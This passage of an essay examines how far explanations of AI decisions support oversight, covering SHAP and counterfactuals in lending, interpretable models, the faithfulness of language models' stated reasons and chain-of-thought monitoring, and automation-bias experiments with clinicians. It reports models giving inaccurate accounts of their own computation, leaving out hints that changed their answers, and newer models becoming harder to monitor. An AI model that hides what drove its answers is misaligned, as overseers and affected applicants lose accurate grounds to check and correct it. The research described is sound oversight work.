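Now take two models that use only two yes/no features. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the applicant has a permanent job and *x*₂ be 1 if she already has another loan, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Model A outputs 1, for approval, when exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs *x*₁/2 + (1 − *x*₂)/2.

| Permanent job (*x*₁) | Existing loan (*x*₂) | Model A | Model B |
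|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both models have an average output of 0.5, and both output 1 for an applicant with a permanent job and no other loan, the input (1,0). SHAP therefore has 0.5 to share out in each case. With two features the formula reduces to

Φ₁ = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1,2}) − *v*({2})].

For model A, fixing only the job leaves the average at 0.5, because half of the people with permanent jobs get 1 and the other half get 0. Fixing only the absence of another loan also leaves it at 0.5. So Φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and by symmetry Φ₂ is also 0.25. For model B, fixing either feature alone raises the average to 0.75, so Φ₁ = ½ (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.75) = 0.25, and Φ₂ is again 0.25.

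The loan officer sees "permanent job +0.25, no existing loan +0.25" whichever model the bank uses. She would naturally take this to mean that a permanent job helps and another loan hurts, which is true of model B. In model A, neither feature helps or hurts by itself. An applicant with no permanent job and another loan to pay off gets 0 from model B but 1 from model A. If the bank uses model A, an officer who relied on the explanation to predict that applicant's result could therefore be wrong by the largest possible margin.

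The explanation does constrain the model. Any model with this output and these SHAP values must give the same output, call it *a*, to people with both features and to people with neither, and must give 1 − 2*a* to people at (0,1). Model A has *a* = 0 and model B has *a* = 0.5. The explanation rules out a model that approves everyone, for example, but if outputs lie between 0 and 1, it allows any output for the applicant at (0,1). A SHAP explanation of her case would distinguish the two models, since each feature would get +0.25 under model A and −0.25 under model B, but her output alone would also distinguish them.

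### When an explanation narrows down the logic

Real credit models use dozens of features, and many, such as income, can take a vast number of values. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conclude that a person can learn something about such a model's other outputs from the explanation of a single output only if she already knows that the model is simple enough.

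Their definition starts from the set of functions that the recipient thinks possible, which could be all decision trees. She sees the output for one applicant and discards every function that would have given a different one. Call the remaining set *F*(predict). Then she sees the explanation and also discards every function that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves *F*(explain). Now draw a random sample *S* of other applicants and list all the patterns of outputs that each set of functions could produce for them. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

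Pr [ the patterns from *F*(explain) are a strict subset of those from *F*(predict) ] > 0.

This definition is easy to meet, because the explanation only has to exclude one pattern of outputs, on samples that may be rare. If the explanation is uninformative, every pattern that was possible before she saw it is still possible afterwards, on practically any finite sample. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter test, based on how well a set of functions can fit random labels. More explanations count as informative under the present definition, so the negative results are stronger.

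The theorem for SHAP covers decision trees that split on one feature at a time. It assumes continuous features, a population in which every region of the data has some probability, and exact SHAP values. SHAP is uninformative for every tree and almost every applicant if the trees can be of any depth, but it is informative if the recipient knows that the tree has at most *K* levels.

The proof is easier to follow with two features, income and account balance. An applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Her SHAP values depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for people who have exactly her income or exactly her balance. When features are continuous, the probability that another applicant drawn at random matches either is zero. One can therefore take the bank's tree, draw a tiny box around each of the other applicants in the sample, and assign any output to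 each box. This shifts the overall average slightly, but a small change in some other region corrects it. The altered tree gives the first applicant the same output and SHAP values as before, whatever outputs the others receive. A tree with *K* levels has at most 2^*K* end points, so this construction fails if the sample leaves none free for correcting the average.

Counterfactual explanations, which name a change in the input that would have changed the decision, have the same problem. "You would have got the loan with $14,000 in your account" gives the decision at one other point, and a sufficiently complex model could give any decision at the points around it. The explanation becomes informative if the provider guarantees that this is the nearest point with a different decision, because everyone closer to the applicant must then also be refused. Günther and colleagues say that in practice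 the algorithms search for a close point and cannot guarantee the closest. Their negative results for complex models hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help.

The theorem assumes continuous features, whereas much of the credit data banks use is categorical. For models defined on a finite grid of values, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when every part of the grid has some probability, which fits the two-feature example. But their proof requires a sample with an applicant in every cell of the grid, and 20 features with five values each make about 95 trillion cells, so an explanation can be informative in this formal sense and still have no practical use.

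A better objection is that the definition considers only what the user can know for certain. A bank is unlikely to use a model that behaves sensibly except in tiny boxes around random people, so a loan officer might reasonably expect similar applicants to get similar scores. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work, and they accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs. But the loan officer's expectation depends on what she already believes about the model, and she can't tell from the explanation whether that belief is wrong.

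### Acting on a counterfactual

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a bet can hurt an applicant. A 32-year-old earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000 before she reapplies. She works out that if she raises her income to $55,000 and saves the extra $5,000 each year, she will have the money at 34.

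Her plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that a higher income would not count against her. It also assumes that the counterfactual is stable, meaning that it still holds when other features change a little. By the time she reapplies, she will be two years older and earning more, and the bank's statement covered neither change. She may also assume that people like her would receive similar advice, which Günther and colleagues call stability around the input.

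She cannot check any of this. The bank might use a random forest, a popular model that combines many decision trees, and its boundary between approval and refusal can be jagged. It could approve her at 32 with $14,000 and refuse her at 34 with the same balance. If she took two years to save the money, she would then be refused, even though the bank's statement had been true. In their formal treatment, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative.

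A loan officer who uses the counterfactual to judge a refusal makes similar assumptions. She would have good reason to distrust a model that approved the application at $14,000 but refused it at $14,500, yet the explanation gives her only the first figure.

### Explanations from a provider with opposed interests

All of these problems arise even when the explanation's provider is honest and helpful. Bordt and colleagues consider a provider that is neither. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so a bank with something to lose can pick from many valid explanations the one that suits it best.

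This takes little effort, as the applicant with 41 points shows. She would have passed the cut-off either without her missed payment or with a longer credit history. If the bank suspects that its record of the missed payment is wrong, it can leave that out and mention only her credit history, which she cannot dispute. Her system has only two features, and larger systems can offer far more choice. On a public dataset that describes German credit applicants by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person using a common black-box model.

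With SHAP, the bank can choose the comparison group. Suppose it compares her only with other applicants who have short histories, and they too have missed half a payment on average. The average score is now 48, her missed payment accounts for the whole difference of −7, and her short history gets 0. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example in which changing the comparison group moved nearly the whole attribution from one feature to another. This could hide discrimination, because a bank that compared women only with other women would report a contribution of zero for sex, however much weight its model gave it.

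Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that performed about equally well and agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. The most troubling result came from breast cancer data, where the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

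These demonstrations use small public datasets and often a single person's data. They show that providers have this freedom, but not how often companies abuse it. A regulator could limit this freedom by prescribing one method and one comparison group. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such a choice as the correct one. That standard seems too strict, since accounting rules prevent a good deal of cherry-picking without being uniquely correct. But the bank would still choose the model, and so keep some influence over the explanations.

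Bordt and colleagues would rather have an examiner ignore the explanations. To check that an explanation relates to the model at all, she must be able to enter cases and see the outputs, and with that access she can look for discrimination or other faults directly. A single query at (0,1) distinguishes model A from model B, which the explanation at (1,0) could not do.

The argument from opposed interests is stronger for the applicant than for the loan officer, because the officer's employer loses money on bad loans and mostly wants her to catch errors. However, the software company that wrote the explanation tool may want its product to look sensible.

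### Stating how far an explanation holds

Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 to repair post-hoc explanations. A card adds a plain-language statement of what the recipient may and may not conclude from the explanation. The provider, which has access to the model, has to work this out so that the applicant does not have to guess.

Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on old German credit data, tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It says this advice holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a checking account. According to the card, her housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents may alter the result. It adds that similar applicants under 26.5, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved, get the same refusal and the same advice.

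A second card is for a doctor whose AI system predicts heart disease. A plot of SHAP values may rise with age, leading the doctor to expect a higher predicted risk for an older patient. But Günther and colleagues found a patient whose predicted risk fell with age even though the plot rose. The plot shows only the share of the prediction attributed to age, and the shares attributed to other features can change when age does. The card therefore adds a band that shows how much the prediction changes when only age varies. If the band is very wide, the doctor knows not to use the plot to forecast how the prediction will change with age.

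Cards meet the formal objection, since a counterfactual is informative once the provider states a region in which it holds. They also partly address the problem of opposed interests, because a card contains claims that someone can prove false and commits the bank to much more than a list of SHAP values does. If an applicant saves 150 Deutschmarks, changes nothing else and is refused again, she has evidence against the bank, unless it has changed its model in the meantime.

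The provider still decides which counterfactual to put on the card, and if a model's outputs change abruptly between similar applicants, an accurate card might report a region too small to be useful. The sample card also describes a fairly easy case, a single decision tree. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misreadings to future user studies. At best, the loan officer learns from a card how the system treats applicants similar to the one in front of her, which covers far more than one case but not the whole rule.

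### Replacing the model with a simpler one

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. She described them as "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues) and wanted developers to use inherently interpretable models instead. These models are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Chung and colleagues make the related point that only the full model describes a neural network's complete mechanism, and that an explanation that was both complete and understandable could replace the model.

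Models A and B support her argument. Each can be described in one sentence, and a loan officer who had read that sentence could predict every output. The officer would not learn as much from any SHAP value for a single case.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin denies that high-stakes decisions generally require a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as income and payment history. Some evidence that Bordt and colleagues collected for another purpose supports her. On both the diabetes and the breast cancer data, a linear model did about as well as a random forest. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models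 with logistic regression, a fairly simple method, and cited interpretability as a reason.

Two small medical datasets cannot settle the question for a bank with millions of records. They are even weaker evidence for a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs, where the features are pixels. The answer may also depend on how strictly "simple" is defined. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of inherently interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still simulate them. A bank that did the same might lose some accuracy.

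A less accurate model could still be worthwhile if it made the overseer more effective. Suppose a black-box model gets 100 of 1,000 applicants wrong and a simple one gets 120 wrong. With the simple model, the loan officer can see where the rule makes no sense for a particular applicant, and she rejects 40 of the 120 wrong scores and 15 of the 880 correct ones. The bank then makes 80 + 15 = 95 wrong decisions, fewer than the 100 it would make if she accepted every score from the black box. But if she spots no more errors than she did with the black box, switching to the simple model has made the bank's decisions worse. Rudin's proposal makes the logic available, but experiments are needed to find out whether people use it.

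Simple models have other drawbacks. Lipton notes that people who know how a credit score works can raise it without becoming better at repaying, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing the rule, but not to keep it from the loan officer. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research on how such models fare when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests.

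### Relying on tests instead of explanations

Writing about medicine in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that people should worry less about explanations and more about whether a system has proved accurate and reliable at its intended task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Lipton had similarly argued that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing.

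London's position fits the oversight requirements fairly well, since Article 13 requires providers to report accuracy but does not clearly require them to explain outputs. It also helps decide where a human overseer is useful. Lipton observed that if a model makes mistakes on the same cases as people do, nobody is worse off if it makes the decisions. Supervision can improve the results if the model fails on cases that people find easy. Separate error rates for different groups of applicants would therefore probably help a loan officer more than a SHAP value for every file.

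Tests can also mislead. Lipton cites a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. A test on further records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had kept them alive.

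Anyone who could read the model would have seen the problem at once. A post-hoc explanation might have revealed it too, since a doctor would surely question a report that asthma had lowered a patient's risk. One such report would be enough of a clue, even if it proved nothing about how the model treats other patients. London could fairly reply that the hospital should have tested the model in its intended use, not only on old records. But such a trial takes time and could put patients at risk, whereas reading a short rule takes minutes. Testing and transparency catch different faults, and London's argument works best where a realistic test is possible and safe.

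The loan officer also can't learn much from reliability figures about an error in one person's file, such as a mistyped income. To find out whether the mistake matters, she needs to enter the correct income and see how much the score changes. She couldn't work out that change from an average error rate or a list of SHAP values.

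## Language models that explain their own answers

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with a language model. The model reads the applicant's file and recommends refusing her, citing a missed payment last year and a credit history shorter than three years. The loan officer can understand this without a manual. If the officer asks why one missed payment matters so much, the model gives another clear explanation within seconds. Its outputs can be interpreted with almost no extra effort, and its underlying logic seems transparent too.

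But the reasons are themselves an output of the model, generated one piece of text after another, just like the recommendation. A provider calculates SHAP values from a model's outputs by a fixed formula, but no formula links a language model's stated reasons to the computation behind its recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, but the loan officer sees only the text, and an unfaithful explanation can be just as well written.

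Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text could have helped cause the model's recommendation, because the model takes it as input when writing the answer, whereas reasons written after the recommendation cannot have caused it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one.

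The model had worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used a memorised addition table for one-digit numbers to work out only the last digit, which is 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

Someone who believed the model's account would make wrong predictions about its mistakes. In this simplified picture, if the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, the model would choose 85, the closest number ending in 5, and its answer would be off by ten. Someone relying on the model's account would look for the error in how it carried the 1, a step it never performed.

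Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and it learned to add separately. Nothing in this process makes its explanations match how it adds, so the mismatch can arise without any intention to deceive.

The explanation still has some value, because anyone who follows the school method can confirm that 95 is right. It justifies the answer without describing what caused it. That is enough for a sum, which has only one correct answer. But a loan file may support decent cases for both refusal and approval, so a good argument for refusal doesn't establish why the model chose it.

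### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each of them typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained what the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model", which approximates part of the original network with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.

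They then ran a question through the stand-in and drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Where the stand-in failed to reproduce the original, they added error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them. Finally, they cut the graph down to its most important parts and grouped related features by hand.

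A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing the real model's internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph indicated an intermediate step for Texas. After the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They tested the last-digit path in a similar way. It was also active when the model completed a citation whose year, 1995, depended on adding a 6 and a 9. Replacing its 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the year to 1998.

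These tests are good evidence that the paths are real, but not that tracing works in general. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tracing how a model assesses a loan file with months of bank statements would presumably be harder than tracing how it does a sum.

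Their medical examples are closer to an overseer's work. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and the model had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, explaining that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph supported this explanation, showing active features for preeclampsia although the word did not appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model became most likely to ask about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

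In another example, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath. The model proposed asking about chest pain and gave a numbered rationale about a possible heart attack. This time the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against the other. The rationales in both examples would look equally professional to a doctor who had only the text.

### Planting a hint in the question

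Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask a question, record the answer, and then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers then check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced answers in which it does.

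In 2023, before reasoning models were available, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and their explanations were plausible but almost never mentioned the pattern.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models that generate long reasoning texts mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, across different types of cue and after allowing for false positives. The paper hypothesizes that rewarding these models by fixed rules may encourage faithful reasoning.

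*Lie to Me* (2026) is the largest recent test, with 41,832 runs on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The share of hint-influenced answers in which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. It was 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues had measured only 39 per cent for the same model. *Lie to Me* offers three likely reasons for the gap. Its hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to notice and mention. The model behind the online service may have changed in the meantime. And another language model judged the answers, using a broader definition of acknowledgement. A provider could therefore nearly double its advertised rate without improving its model. Comparisons between models within one study are more informative than any single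 percentage.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested a different link, between the reasoning text and what the model later tells the user. The experimenters inserted a thought into the reasoning text, for example that the model should avoid naming Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected item in 99.7 per cent of answers without an inserted thought, but in only 43.6 per cent after a plausible one and 26.4 per cent after an extreme one. The reasoning text therefore affects what the model writes after it.

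The models seldom disclosed this influence. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 35.3 per cent of the time for plausible thoughts and 5.1 per cent for extreme ones. For extreme thoughts, the rate was 1.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 17.9 per cent for the much larger Qwen3-235B. This matters for the bank's choice of product because a loan officer who sees only a polished summary may miss reasons that appear in the reasoning text. Disclosure was lowest for extreme thoughts, the kind of influence she would most want to know about.

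### What a missing mention proves

If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning text does not mention it, the text is an incomplete explanation. The reasons in the text may still have played a part, since the hint may only have decided between options that the model had otherwise weighed as described. The model also may not have hidden anything, because the addition example shows that a model can lack an accurate account of its own method. In a single case the answer might even have changed by chance, since language models often give different answers to the same question, but the rates are meaningful because they come from many runs.

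Reasoning text can mention a hint without giving it as the reason for the answer, and a lenient judge may count that mention as an acknowledgement.

For the loan officer, the rates determine how much reassurance she can take from silence. Suppose some files contain a note in which the branch manager hopes for a refusal. The note should carry no weight, but it tips 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations. If the reasoning text mentions the note in 75 of those 100 cases and in no others, 925 recommendations come without a mention, and the note tipped 25 of them, or 2.7 per cent. In general, if an improper factor tips a share *p* of recommendations and the text mentions it in a share *m* of those, the risk that remains when the text is silent is

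*p* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *p* × *m*).

At the 39 per cent disclosure rate that Chen and colleagues measured, the probability is 6.3 per cent. At DeepSeek-R1's 5.1 per cent disclosure rate for extreme inserted thoughts, it is 9.5 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent the officer would have assumed before reading anything. She cannot know which of these rates applies to her bank's model and to the kind of factor that worries her.

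### Reasoning text as a source of warnings

Reasoning text can help reveal misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several rival laboratories, acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour but recommends investing in it alongside other safeguards.

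This is compatible with the hint experiments, because reasoning text can be useful as a warning even when it is incomplete as an explanation. If the text mentions the branch manager's note, the loan officer has good reason to look again, whether or not it includes everything else that influenced the answer. A monitor is still useful if it catches three problems in four, but an explanation that omits the decisive reason in one case out of four is a poor basis for telling an applicant why the bank refused her.

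The warnings may not always be available. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's report, that different training methods or simply larger models could erode them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

Signs of this had appeared by December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank that buys the newest system may well see lower acknowledgement rates than the hint experiments found, because those experiments used older and weaker models.

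### Translating internal activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, the alternative is to read it from their internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes this activity in words. At each point in a text, a language model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model turns that list into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Trained versions of the tool recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers.

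Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanatory tool's descriptions, the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and relied on that figure instead of the calculator's. Tracing supported this account. The user received a correct answer but a misleading impression of where it came from. The same could easily happen in a bank, where a loan officer would think she was looking at an affordability calculator's figure when the model had used its own.

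The tool has also uncovered a fault that affected many conversations, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

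But the descriptions include some invented details. For a passage about Korean history, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which training did not reduce. They trust broad themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur at several points in the text. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because anyone can check those. Nobody can look up what the model "believed", so they confirm claims about that by other methods, such as tracing or editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

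The tool is also impractical for covering a whole text of more than about ten thousand tokens (words or parts of words), because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Its descriptions cover what a model represents at one point, but not the algorithm the model is running. In the addition example, a description might have included that the sum was near 92, but it could not have explained how the two paths work. Even a flawless description of this kind would not make the underlying logic transparent.

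Such tools are improving quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a kind that takes less computation, using a single mathematical operation per layer to read out the concepts a model is using. Their improved version detects intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, though they call the result preliminary.

Meanwhile, the leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. A year later, Lindsey reported the same shift at Anthropic, which had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms in full and easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools but does not consider them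 reliable enough to be its main protection. All these tools need access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model over the internet does not normally have.

### What the loan officer can infer from a fluent explanation

The user can treat the model's explanation as an argument and check it. She can look in the file to see whether the applicant missed a payment, and in the bank's lending policy to see whether one missed payment justifies a refusal. This works even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, just as the school method of addition can confirm a sum that the model worked out differently. She can catch invented facts and bad arguments this way if she does the checking, though persuasive prose may well discourage her from doing it.

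She cannot infer from the explanation that nothing else affected the decision. If the model refused the applicant because of the manager's note, its explanation could cite the missed payment instead, and every statement in it would still be true. She also cannot use the explanation to predict the next case, just as she could not with the SHAP values of a complex model.

As with a mistyped income, the way to find out whether the note mattered is to change the file and run the model again. Because the answers vary, this takes several runs with the note and several without it. Nine refusals in ten runs with the note and two in ten without it would be much stronger evidence than anything the model wrote about its reasons.

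## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI advice

A loan officer who doubts a recommendation can check the file, or change it and run the system again, but in practice nobody tells her which recommendations to doubt. Researchers have tested how often people in her position notice a wrong recommendation.

In the usual experiment, participants decide a series of cases whose answers the researchers already know. Either each participant decides some cases alone and others with advice from an AI system, or one group gets advice and another doesn't. Some of the advice is wrong, often by design, and the researchers count how many participants follow the wrong advice.

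That count needs a baseline, because people make mistakes without help too, and often the same ones as the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain questioned simulated patients in 260 consultations. An AI assistant produced diagnoses every time, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen part of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't. Counting only the first figure would blame the assistant for many errors that doctors make anyway. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. The assistant also helped doctors include the right diagnosis in a list of up to three, which they did in 74.6 per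 cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it.

Researchers distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, the loan officer might refuse an applicant because of a score based on a mistyped income. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to flag, as the officer would if she approved a loan on a forged payslip because no warning appeared on her screen.

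### Early results from flight simulators

Both terms come from research on cockpit automation by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

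Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

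A second experiment tested remedies. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 among those who had to check and 3.84 among those who could. The training had no effect on omission errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second crew member affected either kind of error.

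These results give some support to Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. But the trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and they were no better than the others at noticing what the aid had missed. The result for two-person crews also casts a little doubt on the Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification, although it doesn't test that rule closely, because the co-pilots had multiplication problems to do and nobody asked them to confirm each instruction separately. Making people accountable may work better than adding a second person. *Check the box!*, a paper on automated personnel selection, cites another flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

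In medicine, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt examined how common automation bias was, what influenced it and what might reduce it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians changed their correct decision to the computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases.

Later experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers supplied the suggestions instead of using a real AI product,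 and hospitals would presumably not keep a product that was wrong so often. The experiment therefore measures how far trust can mislead a specialist, not how often it does so in hospitals.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers in Beijing used a real AI system with its natural errors. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to decide from 200 knee scans whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which helps to stabilise the knee, had ruptured. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it, at least 14 days apart and in random order. This produced 8,000 pairs of readings, which allow a comparison of whether each clinician was right about a scan with and without the AI.

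| Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Share of readings, AI right | Share of readings, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3% | 1.3% |

With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and clinicians corrected 833 of their own mistakes after seeing a correct AI diagnosis. In 132 readings, however, a clinician who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors, 45.5 per cent of the 290 that clinicians made with the AI, to automation bias.

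The arithmetic is right, but 45.5 per cent probably overstates the AI's effect. In 0.8 per cent of readings, about 64 of them, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong. The advice can hardly have caused those changes. Scans that the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too, and a clinician who reads a hard scan twice may give different answers. Some of the 132 changes for the worse must have happened in the same way. The percentage is also a share of a small number of mistakes, not of all diagnoses.

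Making the clinicians aware of the AI's errors did not stop it from misleading them. Before the test, they learned how accurate the AI was and saw examples of its mistakes. The researchers told them not to rely on it completely, particularly when its confidence was low, and the screen showed that confidence with a colour. Yet misleading advice did the most damage when the AI's stated confidence was only 25 per cent. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. The clinicians knew that the system made errors but did not realise that they had adopted some of them, and they could not have learned this from an instruction manual.

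General orthopaedic clinicians gained most from the AI, rising from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent, but they were also more easily swayed than the sports medicine experts. The researchers suggested hiding the AI's diagnosis where it was more likely to mislead than to help, which applied to 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that this would have prevented 55 of the 132 misled readings. Total mistakes would have fallen by less, from 290 to 265, because clinicians would also have lost some good advice. The researchers calculated these estimates from the existing readings and did not test the approach on people.

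### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

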